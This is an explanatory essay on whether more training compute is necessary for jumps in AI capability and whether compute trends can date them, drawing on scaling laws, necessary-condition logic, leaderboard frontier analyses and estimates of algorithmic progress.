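# Is more compute necessary for jumps in AI capability, and can it say when they will come?

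## What does it mean for compute to be necessary without fixing the date?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and, because the totals are enormous, compare models by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Many forecasters believe that large jumps in what the best AI systems can do require more training compute than earlier systems had, but that nobody can predict the date of the next jump from a chart of rising compute.

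It is consistent to believe that more compute is necessary for jumps in AI capability and that it can't tell us when they will come. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the example of a lottery ticket, which a person needs in order to win but which doesn't guarantee a win. Someone who buys a ticket every week still doesn't know which week, if any, they will win.

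The claim is hard to test because "compute", "jump" and "necessary" can each mean several things. It is true for some combinations of these meanings and plainly false for others.

### Counting compute

Compute in this sense is the total number of operations, which people often confuse with speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the training compute.

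Outsiders rarely know how many chips a developer ran, so for language models they usually work from the model instead. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost per token. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then requires a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, and which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six:

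training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to a Meta Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a single A100 GPU about 3,800 weeks at its full rated speed.

The factor of six is a rule of thumb. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes under 10% of the total compute. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, uses values from 5 to 8 depending on the design of the network. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the usual calculation counts only those active parameters. An error of a third hardly matters when the models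 being compared differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Which operations go into the total matters more. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token of a huge body of text. They then shape it for use in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three pieces of computation in reinforcement learning: a forward pass to generate the attempt, a second forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and an ordinary training step. Each forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, so the total is about ten, compared with six for the training step alone.

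The training total excludes two other uses of compute. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it runs, for example while it reasons at length before answering. Experimental compute is what researchers use for trial runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates experimental compute for individual innovations by adding up the FLOP used to develop each one. The same chips can serve any of these purposes, so knowing that a laboratory has more compute doesn't tell us how much of it went into training.

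Analysts disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because the known formulas relate performance to pre-training compute and because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually adds only around 1%. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, which they quote, also counts post-training and the generation of synthetic data. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argued in a joint post with Google DeepMind writers that even the sum of pre-training and post-training leaves a lot out. One of their examples is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". If the student ends up nearly as good as the teacher, compute will seem dispensable unless the teacher's training is counted too. A fair test of whether compute is necessary has to include all of these stages, since otherwise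 a developer could make compute look unnecessary by moving it to a stage that nobody measures.

### What a scaling law states

During pre-training, researchers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 2.66 in the usual units means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 7%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to compute, model size or data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in compute, provided that the developer chose the best model size for the budget and had enough data:

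L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss and C is compute in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. One petaflop-day gives a loss of about 2.66. Ten give about 2.37, which is 11% lower, and every further factor of ten takes off another 11%. The exponent is small, so progress along this curve is expensive: halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or roughly a million. (The constants depend on how one cuts text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to them. They also note that the curve has to flatten somewhere before zero.)

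The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the least compute with which a developer can reach a chosen loss using the kind of network and training that Kaplan and colleagues studied. This minimum is an example of a compute requirement, the smallest amount of training compute that will achieve a given capability with the methods known at a given date. The scaling law therefore implies that a certain amount of compute is necessary, but it has no variable for time, and it predicts loss, which is only an indirect measure of the abilities people care about.

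### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is either an improvement in what the best systems can do that is large compared with the preceding trend, or the appearance of an ability that earlier systems lacked. Whether a change counts as either kind depends on what one measures.

Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, the second of which had extra training in reasoning. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. These are gains of 29 and 45 points, but errors fell by a little more than half on the first test and by nine-tenths on the second. The size of the jump therefore depends on the test and on whether it is measured in points or errors. On a test where GPT-4o already scored 95%, there would have been almost no jump to measure.

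Steady improvement can also produce a jump in scores when tasks are graded pass or fail. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes about 35%, and at 95% it finishes about 60%. Someone who scored only finished tasks would see the system go from nearly useless to fairly good, even though its accuracy on each step had risen gradually.

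Composite indices have the same problem. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) scores capability from 0 to 1, where 1 means AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The simulated frontier takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about 3 more to reach 1. This apparent jump depends on how the modellers chose to space the scale, and a different spacing could turn the same history into a straight line. Testing the claim therefore requires specifying the measure, and the trend that the jump is supposed to break, before looking at the compute.

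*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions of "frontier". Some people mean the most capable models at a given date, and others mean models above some amount of training compute. The compute definition would make it true by definition that frontier models use a lot of compute, so a frontier model here has to mean one of the most capable models at a given date, however its developers made it.

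### Necessary, sufficient, and the cases in between

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. In practice, people use "necessary" much more loosely. Swartz discusses a textbook that lists good batteries among the things one needs to hear music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. Strictly, the batteries aren't necessary, because an adapter and a wall socket can supply the power one needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the similar example that using the key is necessary for opening a locked front door, provided that one means to open it in the normal, non-violent way. Statements about necessity usually carry a proviso like this, and disputes about them are often about the proviso.

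A cause may be neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gives the example of investigators who blame a house fire on a short-circuit. They know it wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house down. They also know it wasn't sufficient, because the fire needed flammable material nearby and no good sprinkler overhead. Mackie argues that they mean the short-circuit was "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", which philosophers abbreviate to an INUS condition. In symbols, the fire happens if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the short-circuit, X is everything else that had to be in place alongside it, and Y covers all the other ways a house can catch fire.

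The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) points out that oxygen is needed whether a short-circuit starts the fire or an arsonist with petrol does. A factor that belongs to every route is a necessary condition in the full sense, and Mackie allows for this. The first half of the claim about AI depends on whether a large amount of compute is more like oxygen or more like a short-circuit. Let A be a training run bigger than any before it, and let X be the architecture, data and know-how that make the run worthwhile. Compute is necessary if every route to a jump includes A, but it is only one route among several if Y, the alternative routes, includes a clever method that works on a modest budget.

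The second half of the claim is about X. A developer can have A and still lack part of X, and a chart of compute does not show when the missing part will arrive.

Mackie also points out that the answer to "What causes influenza?" depends on whether the question is about people in general or about people already exposed to the virus, only some of whom fall ill. He calls the background that the questioner holds fixed the causal field. Two people can therefore give different causes for the same jump in AI capability and both be right, if one holds methods fixed and cites differences in compute while the other holds compute fixed and cites differences in method.

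### Three readings of the claim

Training any model takes some compute, so the claim that compute is necessary is informative only if it specifies how much is needed and under what background conditions. Three versions of the claim are in common use, and people switch between them without noticing.

Reading (a) is that compute is necessary with the methods of the day. Given what developers know at some date, nobody can reach a certain capability with less than a certain amount of training compute. A team would refute this by reaching the capability with far less compute, using only techniques already known at that date. A model that needed less compute two years later because of new techniques would not refute it. Defenders of reading (a) should list the known techniques in advance, because otherwise they could attribute any saving to a new technique after the fact.

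Reading (b) is that the first system to reach a given level of capability needs more training compute than earlier systems had. It would be refuted if the first system to reach a level used no more compute in total, including its teacher models, than predecessors that fell short. Later imitators that need less compute don't count against it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of national AI programmes, observes that a fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap, but that a country relying on this is by definition behind the frontier.

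Even if reading (b) has no exceptions, it might hold only because the richest laboratories have both the most chips and the best researchers. Philosophers have a standard example of this kind of regularity. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London regularly go home a moment later, but the hooters don't cause them to leave.

Reading (c) is that any possible method, known or unknown, needs some minimum amount of compute to reach the capability. A single success with less compute, at any date, would refute it. Confirming it would take a mathematical or physical argument, because no survey of existing methods can rule out one that nobody has thought of yet. Without a number for the minimum, reading (c) is only the truism that training takes some operations.

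Some of these readings can be true while others are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain ability requires 10²⁵ FLOP this year and the largest run anybody can afford is 10²⁴, so nobody achieves it. Next year someone finds a better method, the requirement falls to 10²⁴, and a laboratory succeeds with a run no larger than last year's. Reading (a) is true in both years, since nobody achieved the ability with less compute than the methods of the time required. Reading (b) is false, because the first system to succeed used no more compute than the systems that had failed. Reading (c) is false for a floor of 10²⁵, though it might still hold for some much lower floor. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in this example and still disagree about whether "compute was necessary", because they are using different readings.

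The other half of the claim, about dates, could also be wrong. If forecasters could consistently and correctly predict the amount of compute at which an ability would appear, they could use the growth of compute to predict when jumps would come.

### Who relies on it

Developers have relied on reading (a) since at least 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used their formulas to work out how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more data. They expected larger models to perform better. Reading (a) is all a company needs to plan its next training run, because it mostly has to work with methods it already has.

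Regulators need something a little stronger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order under President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Such thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. But a legal threshold stays fixed while methods improve, and reading (a) doesn't guarantee that next year's dangerous model will still need this year's compute. Heim and Koessler accept this, and recommend thresholds only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

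Forecasters and economists often assume in their equations that compute is necessary. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, total compute doubles every six months, and the pace of progress equals research productivity multiplied by research compute raised to a power. With the power set at one half, four times the compute gives twice the pace, and no compute gives no progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead holds the stock of chips fixed and asks whether AI systems doing research could still speed up progress. Compute in that model means the inference compute that runs the automated researchers, and Tadepalli says explicitly that the model leaves open whether a shortage of training or experimental compute would hinder this.

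Models like these do produce dates, such as the 15 months to the halfway point in *Prizes*. That figure depends on how fast compute grows, but also on how productive the modellers assume research to be at each level of capability and on the exponent they apply to research compute.

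## Have the most capable models needed the most compute?

In public data up to early 2025, the highest-scoring models had usually been trained with a great deal of compute. But some of the most important compute figures in that data are guesses, and there are hardly any figures for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Looking at the edge instead of the average

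If high scores require a lot of training compute, no model should combine little compute with a high score. On a chart that plots each model's test score against its training compute, with compute along the bottom, the upper-left corner should therefore be empty. An upward trend across the chart wouldn't show that compute is necessary, only that models with more compute score higher on average.

Models in the lower-right corner, which used a lot of compute without becoming especially capable, don't matter for this test, because a developer can waste a large training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a possible example. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

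Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, turned the search for an empty corner into a statistical method. Management researchers often claimed that something was "necessary but not sufficient" for success and then tested the claim with a correlation or a regression. Dul illustrates the problem with the GRE, a test for applicants to American graduate schools. An applicant whose score is too low will be rejected, however good the rest of the application is, but an ordinary regression assumes that more of one factor can always make up for less of another. Dul instead draws a "ceiling line" along the border between the empty corner and the dots.

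The formal statement in *NCA's mathematical backgrounds*, a chapter of an online guide to the method, is short:

Y ≤ f(X)

For AI models, X is compute, Y is the score, and f is the ceiling. Inverting the formula shows that a score of y requires compute of at least f⁻¹(y), the compute requirement defined in the previous section. According to the chapter, a single factor can predict that an outcome will not occur, but predicting that it will occur normally takes a combination of factors.

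If few cases have a low X, the corner may be empty by chance, according to another chapter, *Data analysis*. It describes a test for this, which is to pair the observed X and Y values at random many times and count how often an equally large gap appears. Necessity can also be trivial, when nearly every case has more than enough X. And because a few dots fix the position of the ceiling, one bad measurement can move it a long way.

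Reading (a) of the claim, that compute is necessary with the methods of the day, predicts that no system in a given period will combine high capability with low compute, so that corner of the plot will be empty. As methods improve, the compute needed for a given capability can fall from one period to the next. Reading (b), that the first system to reach a level of capability needs more compute than its predecessors, applies only to systems that set a new record.

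### The edge for open models

The largest attempt to locate the edge is Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They took about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and tested about 2,400 more themselves, with releases up to March 2026. Most are post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models. Compute here means the base model's pre-training compute.

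Zhang and colleagues do not use the best score at each level of compute. The best of 500 models will usually beat the best of 50 even if the two groups are equally good, and some top scores are suspicious. One model built on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The next best model with the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but leaked test questions are an obvious possibility.

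They therefore fitted, for each test, a curve that 98% of models should fall on or below. In the fitting, a model above the curve counts about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, and this pushes the curve towards the top of the cloud. The curve has the form

edge = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

where C is compute, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the fit determines the other four numbers.

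This is a softened version of Dul's test because it allows exceptions, which strict necessity does not. It is also biased, because Zhang and colleagues require β to be zero or more. The curve therefore can't fall as compute rises, whatever the data, so its upward slope is not evidence that greater capability requires more compute.

Comparing the curve with alternatives gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the models of one period and tested it on the models of the next. On the measure used for fitting, its error was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. They also tried giving each band of compute its own level, which allowed the edge to fall from one band to the next. This did slightly worse than the curve on later models, so forcing the edge to rise doesn't seem to have distorted the fit much. Compute does help to predict the edge, but the improvement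 is modest.

The fitted curves give an attainable score for any budget. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model of the previous section used, the scores are:

| Test | What it measures | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Edge from one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat at first |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
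| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Moved upwards |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is looser than it sounds, because a share of 96% would mean twice as many models above the curve as intended. The periods were also short, and the last three covered only three months each. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves are a harder check, since they include releases from the year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. On every test except mathematics, nearly all the best scores still fell below the old curves. This supports reading (a) for open models, because developers had another year to improve their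 methods and on most of these tests still didn't get past the old curve without more compute.

In mathematics, by contrast, attainable scores rose over time, though among the newest models they rose mainly at the high-compute end. Yet models with few parameters also became much better. In a separate analysis by parameter count, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%.

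These findings are compatible because a small model can use more compute than a large one if it is trained on many more tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while one with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes only 8.4 × 10²³. People often overlook the number of tokens when a small model beats a large one, and conclude too soon that compute has stopped mattering.

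The thousands of dots show a lot about what post-training can do with a given base model but much less about how the edge changes with compute, because many of them share a base model. The leaderboard has 633 entries descended from Llama 3 8B alone, all at the same point on the compute axis. Zhang and colleagues list just 26 base models with ten or more entries built on them in at least one period.

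The result also depends on the test. On an older version of the leaderboard, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to old tests or contamination, meaning test questions had got into the training data. Once small models get nearly everything right on a test, compute looks unnecessary, but only for that test. Zhang and colleagues also looked at a smaller group of leading models, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, showed no such pattern.

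### How much of the progress at the top came from compute

Leaderboards of open models say little about the record-setters, which are mostly closed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cover both kinds. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and compute figures for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

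ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

In this equation, y is the score corrected for random guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, which is zero when y is 50% and has no upper limit. The period term captures improvements in method that all developers share. The developer term is the "secret sauce", meaning whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute. The model term is whatever is left over.

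Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any of the other terms by β and raising 10 to the result gives its equivalent in compute. The period term for the last part of the sample is 0.69, so a developer using the methods of late 2022 and 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10 to the power 0.69/0.79) to match a model from that period.

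All of this gain came early. The period term was already 0.70 for models released between October 2023 and June 2024, and it was no higher for later models. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the edge for MMLU-Pro was stable from mid-2024 on.

A regression like this describes how models score on average at a given level of compute, not how the best ones score. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and compute, period and developer together leave 47% unexplained. By Dul's reasoning, neither number is evidence against compute being necessary. To look at the record-setters, Mertens and colleagues compare the best model at the start of the sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold, from 10²³·⁹ to 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP.

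They attribute 77% of the first model's performance to compute, and 88% of the second's. These percentages depend on where the zero point is set for each term. The change between the two models doesn't, so it's easier to interpret. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the difference between OpenAI and Meta +0.3, and the leftover model term −1.3. (The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding.) So compute alone would more than account for the rise, and GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for a model of its size.

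GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient model, or its compute figure may be too high. OpenAI has not published a figure. Mertens and colleagues took theirs from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates undisclosed figures, and warned that such estimates are very uncertain. If that figure is 30 times too high, compute grew about 170-fold and compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 1.8.

The result also depends on the slope. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the 61 larger models from major developers, β was 0.47. With that slope, even the full 5,000-fold growth in compute contributes only 1.7 of the 2.5, and the shared improvement in methods is about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. With both the lower slope and the lower compute figure, compute contributes about 1.0, which is still a large part of the rise but no longer most of it.

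Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and report that compute was still the main driver. The best model at the end of that smaller sample is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a score of 73.2% and 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. That figure seems to overstate its training compute. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by all the parameters and by the tokens gives 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, but the usual method counts only the active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

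On that count, DeepSeek-V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, not 80 times as much. At the original slope, a fourfold increase would explain roughly 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds, and better methods of some kind would have to explain the rest. So the check that ought to reassure us about GPT-4.5 may do the opposite. It doesn't refute reading (b), because DeepSeek was catching up with closed models that had already scored higher. But it does suggest that the argument depends heavily on the 5,000-fold figure.

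### The same score with less compute

Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get far more from a given amount of compute than others. They estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turn compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On the mathematics test, the gap is 186-fold. Some of this variation must come from errors in the compute figures, because the estimate of each model's efficiency includes any mistakes in the data, but it's hard to believe that all of it does.

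For comparison, the models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. A good method can therefore make up for much of the difference in compute between two models, but not for the whole range.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute that any model had needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after the correction for guessing. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that score at the start of the sample with 10²³·¹ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction. The reduction is about 8,000-fold if they include small developers, but they don't report those results in detail, and one odd entry can distort a minimum over hundreds of obscure models.

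The 50-fold figure also has a problem, because it leaves out some of the compute behind Minitron 4B. Nvidia made the model by cutting down one with 15 billion parameters and retraining what remained to imitate the original. The total of 10²¹·⁴ FLOP doesn't include the larger model's training, just as totals for distilled models can leave out the teacher's. That is why it's only enough to train a model with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, which is tiny by modern standards.

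Even so, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell quickly, so reading (c) is false if it puts the permanent minimum near a particular year's requirement. This is weaker evidence about high scores, because models had already passed 15% in January 2023.

### Why the pattern could mislead

All of this evidence is observational. Developers chose how much compute to give each model, and a company will give more to a method it expects to work well. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how capable a model the best team could have trained with the same care and a hundredth of the compute.

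Compute also rose over time. The record-setting models of 2025 were both larger and newer than those of 2023, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of size from that of release date. Mertens and colleagues address this by comparing models of different sizes within the same period, which works only if the small and large models are otherwise alike. Their developer term helps by removing any fixed advantage that a rich company has. But it can't account for a company's improvement over time, and they had few models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

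Their equation also assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and large runs. If some methods help only at large scale, as the next section discusses, there is no clean way to separate the method's contribution from that of compute.

The upper-left corner may also look emptier than it is. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its standard of notability or to have public documentation. Missing models matter more at the frontier than among open models, because a frontier chart may have only a dozen dots, and one more could change the edge. The open-model leaderboard already contains hundreds of small models whose makers were plainly trying to get high scores.

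Both studies mostly measure pre-training. Zhang and colleagues leave out post-training compute, and Mertens and colleagues include fine-tuning tokens only where developers report them. Neither study includes the trial runs behind a model, which Epoch AI counts separately from the final training run. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while they reason. With those models added, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor. Reasoning models led most rankings soon after March 2025, so a sample that ends in that month can't show what produced the later records.

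### The missing figures for 2026

Extending the test to 2026 requires a compute figure for each leading model, but developers rarely publish one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to estimate an unpublished figure from the type and number of chips, the length of the run, and the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Several of these inputs may themselves be assumptions, so Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its compute figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. If two models have the same estimate, each accurate only to within a factor of 30, one could have used hundreds of times as much compute as the other.

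Some compute estimates, however accurate, can't be used to test whether high benchmark scores need a lot of compute, because they were derived from those scores. Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 important models this way for an analysis of Chinese and other models. The method is reasonable for tracking national trends, but using its estimates to test whether high scores need a lot of compute would be circular.

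Capability scores are much easier to find than training-compute figures. Epoch AI scores the leading models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 in April 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 162.5 in June, without compute figures beside them. The ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from mid-September to 18 November 2026, cover topics such as capability scores, chip sales and spending on coding agents, but none announces a training-compute estimate for a named model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers, but these are company totals, not figures for individual models.

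Among less formal sources, Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the compute of the largest known training run month by month up to August 2026, and it is still growing exponentially. Poleg warns that the recent figures and those for undisclosed models are uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model might have 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic probably uses. Even if that is right, it isn't enough to estimate the model's training compute, because Anthropic has published neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens.

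The evidence for reading (a) is fairly good, but it comes mainly from open models, and mathematics is a partial exception. Reading (b) fits the public record up to early 2025, although the size of the effect depends heavily on a guess about GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't yet plot capability against compute for the record-setting models of 2026.

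## Can better algorithms take the place of more compute?

The main objection to the idea that capability jumps need more compute is that reaching any fixed capability takes less and less compute. GPT-3 was one of the most capable language models of 2020. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that it scores much higher than GPT-3 on the knowledge test MMLU. If five years of better methods can produce that improvement without extra compute, perhaps the next jump could come from better methods too.

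### How much compute a better method saves

Researchers express the value of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance. Suppose that an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³. The gain is 4. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain since some reference date. A developer who spends 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method therefore has 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, and should get the result that the old method would have given with a run four times as large. (This assumes that the gain is the same for large runs as for small ones, which turns out to matter a great deal.)

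In these terms, better methods and more chips are interchangeable. Making its methods four times as efficient helps a developer as much as quadrupling its compute. If that is right and methods improve quickly, more compute is only one way to get a jump in capability.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the usual starting point. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year across models from 2012 to 2023. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

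Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

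This estimate depends on only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of about 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20-fold. A lower k means compute seems to help less, so in the formula, methods account for more of the same progress. Across the three generations, the possible rates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation. MIRI used a simpler method. It took a threshold on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found each model that reached the threshold with less compute than any model before it. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate at which the compute needed fell. MIRI did this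 for thresholds from 5 to 60. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the thresholds MIRI trusted most was about 60-fold.

The differences compound quickly, as the last column shows for an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
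| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The weighted average is the least trustworthy figure. The rates behind it range from about 9-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which seems to have used far more compute than it needed. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which available estimates suggest passed the same threshold with much less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges in its full version that nobody invented a tenfold improvement in that week. When a commenter objected that models like Grok 3 drove the result, MIRI removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. Despite the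 objection, the commenter and MIRI made similar predictions. For the year from September 2025, the commenter predicted a 13-fold fall in the compute needed for a high score, and MIRI predicted a 20-fold fall.

Some of the gap between 3 and 16 comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. MIRI's scores include the benefits of post-training, but its compute figures leave out most of the compute used for post-training, as well as the compute used for inference. One of MIRI's checks compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, came out 7.5 months later, and used about a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons at length before answering, so it produces many more tokens and costs more to use, which offsets part of the saving in training.

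These studies are also observational, so none can show what 2023's methods would have achieved with 2025's compute. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could have badly distorted the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies and wrote the Epoch AI article, calls this a potentially devastating objection to his own work. His best guess for all of training is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

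So the compute needed for a fixed capability probably falls several-fold every year. It is hard to be more exact than that.

### Catching up is easier than leading

MIRI's figure measures how fast other developers can catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, while the claim about jumps is about the first system to reach it. There is good reason to expect catching up to be faster, because followers know that the level can be reached, often know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the output of the leader's model.

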